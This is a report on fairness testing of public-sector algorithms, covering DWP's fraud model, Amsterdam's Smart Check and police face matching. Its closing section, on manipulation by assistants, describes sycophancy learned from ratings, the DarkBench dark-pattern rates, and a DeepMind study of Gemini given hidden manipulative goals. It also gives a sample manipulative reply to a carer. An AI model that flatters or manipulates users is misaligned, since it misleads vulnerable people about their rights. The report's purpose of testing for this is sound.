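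When claimants apply, they can choose whether to answer questions about these traits. DWP analyses a trait only if at least 70% of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". Among the claimants the model flagged, the response rate fell below that level.

The rule guards against missing data hiding unequal treatment. Suppose 10,000 white and 10,000 Black claimants ask for an advance, and the model flags 500 of the white claimants and 1,000 of the Black ones, so the true ratio is 2. Suppose also that only 45% of the flagged Black claimants answer the question about race, perhaps because they distrust the department, while 75% of everyone else does. The available data then contain 375 flags among 7,500 white claimants (5%) and 450 among 7,200 Black claimants (6.25%). The measured ratio is 1.25, just inside the acceptable range, even though the model flags Black claimants twice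 as often.

An authority that declines to publish a misleading figure still does not know the true one. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department also could not check combinations of traits, such as whether the results for older claimants came mainly from older women or older disabled people, and it acknowledged that a disparity in one trait might be due to another.

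An authority that gets too few responses to an optional page in its application form could survey a few thousand randomly chosen claimants, both flagged and unflagged. An independent body could run the survey and never pass individual answers to the fraud team. Interviewers could follow up people who did not reply, which would achieve a much higher response rate than the optional page. The authority could also calculate how far the result would move under the best and worst assumptions about people who did not answer, and publish that range. A wide range would show readers how uncertain the result is. These methods cost money and involve sensitive data, but an authority that cannot find out how a model affects disabled people has weak grounds for saying that it treats them fairly.

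### DWP's conclusion and the response

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. The department relied heavily on its safeguards. A person makes every decision, a refused claimant may ask again, and the flagged requests that caseworkers approved took a median of one day longer than those no fraud check had flagged. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis.

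A median delay of one day suggests that the typical wait is short, but it does not show how long the longest waits are, and these matter a great deal to people who are asking for an advance because they have no money. The National Audit Office also noted that flagged claimants must provide extra evidence, so groups that the model flags too often have to do more of this work. Human review prevents some wrong refusals, but it also creates this extra work.

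Campaigners had been pressing for these figures for some time. DWP carried out an earlier analysis in 2024 but did not publish it, saying that publication would help fraudsters. It said in its annual report that the results raised no "immediate concerns". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a version under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that this version showed statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, found similar disparities in internal documents about the advances model and several pilot tools.

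After the 2025 assessment, critics also questioned whether the model's savings justified its effects on claimants. Schofield (2025), the department's top official, reported in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) that the savings were less than £5 million over three years from about 7,000 refused requests, or at most about £700 per refusal. The National Audit Office found that DWP had no separate estimate of what the model cost to build and run. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that such small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

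This criticism seems stronger than a charge of bias alone, because DWP justified the disparities partly by the scale of fraud and the model's effectiveness, and a low return weakens that case. The department replies that the model is one of several controls, which together have prevented much more fraud. According to Schofield's letter, estimated fraud on advances was £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap considerably, and DWP does not regularly run random checks to measure fraud in advances precisely.

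The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of European citizens under the Brexit agreements, later took a more favourable view. In August 2026 it closed an inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality and took no further action, as recorded in its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The IMA had seen classified evidence from DWP that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model, and it concluded that the citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

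That conclusion goes further than the public evidence. A model without a field for nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often through proxies, and DWP's annex shows a flag rate 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals. The IMA is responsible only for certain European citizens, who may have had a lower rate, but the annex does not separate them from other non-UK nationals. Nobody outside the department can check this without figures broken down by nationality.

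On 10 July, before the IMA closed its inquiry, DWP wrote to Parliament about how well the model works (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In October the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review, but a claimant who has to send extra documents may see little difference between a review and a fraud investigation.

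The department is now testing AI for a much larger task. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that a new model would help choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, and that staff would still make all the decisions. These reviews demand more of claimants than a check on an advance does. Claimants normally have two weeks to supply evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

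The reviews already affect some groups more than others, even though DWP has so far chosen cases using simple rules and random selection. In its October 2024 equality analysis, DWP found that people with certain protected characteristics were overrepresented because error was likely to be more common among them. DWP considered this justified because targeting found about 12 percentage points more error. National Audit Office figures make that benefit look less certain. In 2024–25 the reviews found errors in 20% of cases, while the random sample behind the official statistics found errors in 24%. DWP objects that the random sample counts much smaller errors. About 740,000 of that year's 924,000 reviews found nothing wrong, so even a small difference in precision between groups would affect thousands of people. DWP should publish the new model's results by group, as percentages as well as ratios,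 before the model starts selecting cases at this scale.

### Changing one trait at a time

A language model that summarises case files produces no flags, so testers can't fill in the four cells. They can use a counterfactual test instead. They take a real record, make a copy that changes only one trait, such as the person's sex, and have the model summarise both versions. Any systematic difference between the summaries must come from that trait.

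To change a man into a woman in a copied record, testers must change names, titles, pronouns and words such as "husband" throughout, since one missed "he" can cause errors in the summary. They should leave out records in which sex matters medically, because a record of a woman with prostate cancer would produce odd summaries for reasons unrelated to bias. They should also summarise each version several times to measure how much summaries of the same record vary.

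Suppose an authority tests 200 pairs of records, all of which mention a recent fall. In 150 pairs both summaries include the fall, and in 20 neither does. In 22 pairs only the man's summary includes it, and in 8 only the woman's. The 170 pairs that agree provide no evidence of a difference between the sexes. If the model ignored sex, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Small tests are rarely conclusive. If only five pairs disagree, even a split of five to nothing would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Testers who compare hundreds of words must also allow for the few that will appear to show bias by chance.

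Rickman's 2025 study of London care records, discussed earlier, applied the method at full scale, generating 29,616 pairs of summaries. It tested Llama 3 and Gemma, with two older models from 2019, BART and T5, as benchmarks. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment (how positive or negative the language was), then counted individual words and themes such as physical and mental health.

The older models showed some differences between men and women, Llama 3 showed no significant differences, and Gemma showed the most, so newer models are not always fairer than older ones. Gemma's summaries also tended to describe men's problems more directly than women's. One summary described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the same record was about a woman, the summary described her as independent and able to manage her personal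 care despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the summaries might reasonably arrange help for the man first.

Gemma used words for physical health about 5% more often for men than for women. That difference is too small to count under the four-fifths rule, but the rule was meant for yes-or-no results, such as whether someone gets a job. An average across thousands of summaries can hide a few in which the model left out something crucial, so testers should have a social worker read the pairs that differ most. The social worker should judge how much care each person appears to need without knowing which summary is about the man.

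This method also works for an assistant that answers questions from the public. Testers can send the same question under several names, or in both fluent and halting English, and check whether every reply mentions the right to appeal. Names are an imperfect way to signal ethnicity because they also suggest age and social class. Using a dozen names for each group reduces the chance that one unusual name accounts for the result.

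Counterfactual tests can also miss disparities in risk-scoring models when groups' records differ in other ways. If nationality is not an input to the advances model, changing it on a request would not change the score, so the model would pass. It would still flag non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, because their real requests differ in other ways. Similarly, if social workers write shorter notes about women's pain, a model may produce poorer summaries for women even though it does not use sex. Swapping the sex in each record cannot reveal this, because both versions contain the same short note. To find it, the authority has to take real records of women and men with similar needs and compare how much of each person's illness the summaries include.

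## Reducing unequal errors and judging whether the repair worked

An authority that finds unequal errors in a risk-scoring model can correct the labels, change the variables, reweight the training data, move the threshold or stop using the model. Each repair has drawbacks, and one that works on old cases may fail on new ones.

Better labels are the most basic repair, because the model learns from them and staff use them to judge its errors. A benefits agency could ask two investigators to re-examine a random sample of old files without seeing the claimant's nationality or the original decision. It would then retrain the model on the labels they agree on. This can remove some of the earlier officials' prejudice and separate fraud from honest mistakes, but it is slow. If each investigator spends two hours on each file, rechecking 3,000 files takes 12,000 hours, or about seven years of one person's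 work.

Dropping a variable takes much less work. Staff can retrain the model without each variable in turn and record how its accuracy and the gap between groups change. The agency should drop a variable that adds little to accuracy but much to the gap. However, the model usually becomes less accurate, and the remaining variables may still act as proxies for protected characteristics. Redefining a variable can preserve more information than dropping it. For example, an agency could replace "missed appointments" with "missed appointments without a medical reason", so that the model does not treat illness as a warning sign. To measure whether the change helped, the agency still needs data on protected characteristics, held separately from the model.

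Raising the threshold for everyone produces fewer wrong flags but more missed cases. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise whichever measure the agency prefers. But two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their nationality or sex, which many legal systems would probably regard as direct discrimination.

Abandoning the model removes its errors but brings back the errors of the process it replaced. Caseworkers can be biased too, so an agency should measure their decisions the same way before assuming they are fairer.

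### How reweighting works

Reweighting changes how much each old file counts in training. Staff sort the files into cells by group and label, then give every file in a cell the same weight:

weight = expected share of the cell ÷ actual share of the cell

The expected share is the proportion of all files that would fall in the cell if group and label were unrelated. It equals the group's share of all files multiplied by the label's share.

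Suppose a city has 1,000 files, of which 400 concern applicants with a non-Western nationality, 500 carry a positive label ("worth investigating") and 260 fall in both groups. If nationality and label were independent, the expected share of files in both groups would be 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. The actual share is 0.26, so each of these files gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.26, or about 0.77.

| Group and label | Files | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
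|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, positive | 260 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, negative | 140 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| Western, positive | 240 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Western, negative | 360 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Before reweighting, 65% of the non-Western files and 40% of the Western ones had a positive label. Afterwards, the weighted share was 50% in both groups, which made proxies for nationality less useful for predicting the label.

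If officials labelled foreign applicants too harshly, the weights bring the model closer to the truth. If the difference in risk between foreign and Western applicants was real, the weights hide it, and the model will overestimate the risk of Western applicants and wrongly flag more of them. The formula gives the same weights in both cases, so only better labels can show which case applies. The weights also balance only the trait that staff chose, and they can fail to help other groups or even leave them worse off.

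### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers screened every application for benefits and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the screening, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

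The model used 15 variables, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable added to a score. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which were a poor sample of ordinary applicants. More than half of the training files were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. These figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains how it audited the model. City officials also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

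The city judged fairness by the share wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It decided against precision, which it thought was too concerned with the model's efficiency. The choice mattered, since the first model looked biased in opposite directions on the two measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
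| Share wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. But when the model flagged a Dutch applicant, the flag was more likely to be wrong than when it flagged a non-Dutch applicant.

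The city had tested this first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few authorities do before launching a model, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Data scientists then reweighted the training files by Western and non-Western nationality, raising and lowering the weights in the same directions as in the worked example. The gap almost disappeared on the earlier applications, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still lists this advantage, although it marks the model as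 out of use.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, even though the city had removed age and several other variables in response to its comments. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the city's register entry lists April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and investigators could now act on its flags. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

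In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte.

### Why the repair failed

The error identity from the previous section accounts for most of the first model's gap. The published rates imply that officials had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch files and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. If the model had been equally precise for both groups and had found the same share of cases in each, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The actual ratio was 1.70. The model found a larger share of the non-Dutch cases, which widened the gap, but it was also more precise for non-Dutch applicants, which narrowed the gap by almost the same amount. The calculation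 does not test whether the officials' labels were correct, so it does not show that non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes.

The identity also helps explain why the reweighting widened the gap in precision while it narrowed the gap in wrong flags. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

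One possible cause of the reversal is drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives. A different mix of people may have applied in 2023, and weights that suited the earlier applications may have overcorrected for the new ones. The identity does not explain the reversal, because the reweighted model had given nearly equal results on the earlier applications.

Chance is another possible explanation. In an invented example, a pilot covers 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flags 120 of the men and 146 of the women, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike, so a trial of this size can leave it unclear whether the model is biased. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports obtained only group totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of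 its own earlier results.

The most likely reason for the rise in investigations is that the threshold was too low. A model trained on mostly positive files tends to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many of them. Raising it would have reduced investigations. But a low threshold does not by itself explain why the errors shifted towards women and Dutch nationals.

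The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the repair, which reweighted by nationality, widened this gap. A spokesperson for the city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

### What people concluded from it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the model could still work and wanted about 12 more months to refine it. But Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, decided it was perhaps too early to use AI for this purpose. He told reporters that the city would not use it to evaluate applicants again.

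Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot began. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also considered it wrong to judge people by such predictions, so more testing would not have satisfied him. He suggested that the city instead look for residents who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

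Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to a process that was also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated, but she had never seen that as a reason to add a model. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought that elected politicians should have debated what counts as justified profiling before officials spent years on the technology. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said that such systems work only if the people affected accept them.

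Stopping the pilot was reasonable on the evidence available. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding errors and led to more investigations, so it offered no benefit that could justify the risk of discrimination. But Berkers's objection still stands. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

### Choosing a threshold for police face searches

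British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The searches use Cognitec's software, which the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a measurement institute, to test. When the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used.

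If a search is for someone whose custody photograph is not in the database, any match is false. The NPL found that such searches produced a false match 5.5% of the time for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, as Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT.

The software was also less accurate for women. At certain settings, it returned false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-matching software, gives a false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women, the highest rate it cites.

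Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. According to the council's documents, this significantly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

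The forces may have been right. If the NPL's rates held in everyday use, false matches could account for only a small part of the fall of 42 percentage points, and most of the lost leads would have included the right person. But CCTV images are often much worse than test photographs, so false matches may have been far more common in practice. The police could have settled this by checking a sample of the lost matches to see how many had identified the right person.

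Outsiders had no chance to question the decision. Home Office ministers knew of the bias by October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the department did not publish the NPL's report until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only a week before publication, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

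The Home Office responded by buying a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in operation in early 2026. It said police could use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". This claim covers only those settings, so a force that lowered the threshold to get more leads might bring the bias back. A test can also fail to find a significant difference because it included too few people.

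CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report on these searches by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches, and that forces did not always record their searches. The 74% may not be directly comparable with the earlier 56%, but it is no evidence that forces had returned to the stricter setting.

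A false match can put an innocent person in custody. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-matching software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. They held him for nearly 10 hours, Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

The ICO also audited police use of face matching and in August 2026 described compliance as "inconsistent overall" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). In November the government announced plans for a new law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition*, 2026). Until Parliament passes such a law, forces have considerable freedom to choose how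 they respond to evidence of bias. Essex Police, for instance, paused its live facial recognition cameras after a study found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

### Rules to set before a live trial

Both cases show why a live trial, like an impact assessment, needs its standards fixed in advance. For a benefit model, the written rules might be:

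- **Measure:** the share wrongly flagged, by sex, age, nationality and parenthood, and for the largest combinations of these.
- **Tolerated gap:** no more than 2 percentage points between any two groups, and no group's share more than 1.5 times another's.
- **Usefulness:** precision at least 10 percentage points higher than that of caseworkers screening similar applications.
- **Stopping condition:** the trial ends if a gap is clearly above the limit at a scheduled review, and pauses at once if the model flags 20% more people than planned.

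These numbers are only examples, and the people affected should help to set the real ones.

The tolerated gap needs to be set as both a difference and a ratio because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the share wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5% in one group and from 1% to 0.05% in another. The difference falls from 4 percentage points to 0.45, while the ratio doubles from 5 to 10. Moon and Guha (2026) prove a similar result in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* for systems that ration help by strict ranking. As help becomes scarcer, the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving it can grow without limit.

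The rules must also cover uncertain results. In a trial with 800 people in each of two groups, a model might wrongly flag 40 people (5%) in one group and 56 (7%) in the other. The measured gap is 2 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 4.3. A manager could truthfully report that the difference was not statistically significant, even though the real gap might be twice the tolerated gap. The model should pass only if the whole margin of error is within the tolerated gap. Otherwise, a biased model could be approved because its trial was too small to show the bias clearly.

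To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 7%, the authority needs about 2,200 people in each group, more than Amsterdam had in its entire pilot. It can collect many of these cases without risk to anyone by having the model score new applications while caseworkers decide them without seeing the scores. Investigators then check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases. The results also allow a direct comparison between the model and the caseworkers, and show whether a repair designed on old files works on new ones.

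Agencies should repeat the test after any change to the model, its training data or its threshold. In the police case, such rules would have required chiefs to decide in advance how many genuine leads they would give up to reduce false matches, and what evidence would justify lowering the threshold again.

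## Testing public-facing assistants for manipulation

An assistant that talks to the public can influence people's decisions, such as whether to claim a benefit or challenge a refusal. It can do this without saying anything false, so tests for hallucination may miss manipulation. Before testing for manipulation, staff have to agree on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### One question, four replies

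Suppose an agency refuses a man a carer's benefit because he reported 33 hours of care a week and the rule requires 35. He asks the agency's assistant whether he should request a review. The assistant could reply in four ways:

| Kind of influence | Reply |
|---|---|
| Informing | "You can request a free review within one month. Last year, 4 in 10 reviews changed the decision. Most take about eight weeks." |
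| Persuading | "I would request a review. You left out the time you spend cooking for your mother, which counts. If it comes to less than two hours a week, the review will probably fail." |
| Nudging | The informing reply, followed by a large "Request a review" button, a smaller "Not now" link and a reminder a week before the deadline |
| Manipulating | "Reviews can take months, and officials may look again at everything you have told us. Most people in your position decide to move on. Shall I close your case?" |

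The manipulative reply uses fear and pressure to conform, and it leaves out the deadline, the success rate and the uncounted hours. Whether advice is manipulative depends on how it influences him, not on whether it recommends a review. An assistant would also be manipulating him if it frightened him into a hopeless review, but honestly explaining why a review would fail would be persuasion.

Nudging changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. It becomes deceptive design if the agency shows "Accept the decision" as a large button and puts the review link three menus away.

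Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Michael Klenk replies that manipulation can happen in the open, and that the manipulator is at fault for being careless about whether the person sees good reasons. Robert Noggle argues that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", such as a false belief or an exaggerated fear. Cass Sunstein's broader account covers influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect, which could include some nudges.

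These differences matter if the carer recognises the scare tactic and gives up anyway. The influence is then not hidden, so it is hard to call it manipulation on the first account, but Klenk and Noggle could still object to it. Klenk's account suits software best, because a chatbot can produce whatever replies work without intending anything.

### The legal test in the European Union

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) interpret each element of these prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission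 publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Clause (a) applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A subliminal technique works outside conscious awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. The carer's assistant would more plausibly fall under "purposefully manipulative", which covers techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or objectively aim to do so. Despite the word "purposefully", no person has to intend the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that learn it from their training data or from human feedback. It excludes incidental manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions.

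To count as distorting behaviour, the technique must aim to change behaviour substantially or be likely to do so. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a particular individual if the system personalises its messages. The agency could not defend itself merely by showing that each of the assistant's sentences was true, because under EU consumer law, which the Commission uses as a guide, accurate information can mislead through the way it is presented.

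Clause (a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. To make an informed decision, a person must know the options and the risks and benefits of each. The carer never learns the deadline or his chances. Clause (b) does not require proof of this impairment, because the people it protects are already less able to resist.

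The changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the carer gives up a benefit worth thousands of pounds a year, the harm is probably significant. If he would have lost the review anyway, the same reply may have cost him nothing. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

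Clause (b) could protect many people who use public services. Under the guidelines, a specific social or economic situation can include temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status, but not loneliness. The Commission does not consider an assistant exploitative just because disabled people cannot use it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the prohibitions set a high threshold and include "some highly subjective elements". An agency could manipulate thousands of people in small ways without clearly meeting that threshold. Other EU laws help only in part. The Digital Services Act bans deceptive design on online platforms, and the rules on unfair commercial practices apply to businesses. Data protection law is more useful because its fairness principle covers any processing of personal data and does not require significant harm. That principle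 could apply if the assistant used the carer's file to choose its arguments.

### Enforcement so far

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). In March, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

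The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) acknowledged in May that there was little practical experience with the prohibitions. The Commission considered the most harmful AI-enabled deceptive and addictive designs already covered and promised to monitor the rest. It found a gap for sexual deepfakes, because software that makes them does not manipulate the victim into doing anything. A separate ban on systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

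Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first checks for prohibited AI practices in telemarketing and other fields (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Fines can reach €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. Public bodies may face lighter penalties than companies, because each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own authorities.

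### How manipulation arises without intent

Training on human ratings can reward flattery as well as confident guessing. Suppose the carer writes that he is sure he qualifies, and raters compare an answer that warmly agrees with one that points out he is two hours short. If raters choose the agreeable answer even 55 times in 100, training on many such comparisons makes the model more likely to agree. This tendency to flatter people or confirm what they already believe is called sycophancy.

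In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company traced the fault partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A public authority that adjusts its assistant to raise satisfaction scores could cause the same problem. A sycophantic assistant might encourage some people to make hopeless claims, but it could also confirm a claimant's mistaken belief that she is entitled to nothing.

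Performance targets can have a similar effect. Suppose an agency tests two versions of its assistant, each with 20,000 people whose claims the agency has refused. With version A, 12% (2,400 people) request a review, and with version B, 9% (1,800) do. If the target is fewer reviews, managers will choose B, even though nobody told the assistant to discourage anyone.

The number of successful reviews shows whether version B did harm. If 60% of the 2,400 reviews under version A succeed, 1,440 people receive money they were owed. If B put off only people whose reviews would have failed, about 1,440 of its 1,800 reviews would still succeed, raising the success rate to 80%. If the rate stays at 60%, only 1,080 succeed, and about 360 people have missed out on money they were owed. Targets for shorter calls carry the same risk, because a call may be shorter when the caller isn't told about the right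 to appeal.

### Counting manipulative behaviour in transcripts

One way to test an assistant is to give it prompts that invite manipulation and count how often it responds badly. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of deceptive design, or dark patterns. They wrote example prompts by hand, used language models to generate more, and reviewed the generated prompts. Three of the tested models then judged all 9,240 responses, including their own, and human experts checked the judging.

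| Behaviour | Meaning | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | Encourages a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its developer's products | 29% |
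| Sycophancy | Is dishonest in order to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often the models manipulate people in ordinary conversations. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

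The test also used models without the instructions and search tools that a public assistant would have, so an authority has to test its complete assistant, with categories that fit its service. A benefits agency, for example, would care little about brand bias but a great deal about sneaking, such as an assistant weakening a claimant's complaint when it rewrites her letter. The authority also needs to check the judges, because Google's Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two judges did.

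Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. Akbulut and colleagues describe several, including OpenDeception, which simulates conversations between AI agents, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. They point out that simulated users may not react the way real people do.

Testers can run a simple check for sycophancy without a simulated user by asking each question twice, once as a person who believes she is entitled to a benefit and once as a person who believes she is not, with all other facts the same. The two answers may differ in tone but should have the same substance. To test for manipulation more generally, they can vary the claimant's distress or confidence and check that every reply mentions the right to a review and the deadline.

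### Measuring what people believe and do

In the Google DeepMind study introduced earlier, Akbulut and colleagues randomly divided participants into three groups. One group read information cards that favoured one side of a question. Another talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive. The third talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but with instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

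Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after either having at least five exchanges with the model or reading a set of cards. They could then act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could offer to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment. In the finance experiments, they could invest a bonus. The funds, food supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

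Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. However, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or willingness to sign a petition. Both had more effect than the cards on these measures, but neither significantly increased donations.

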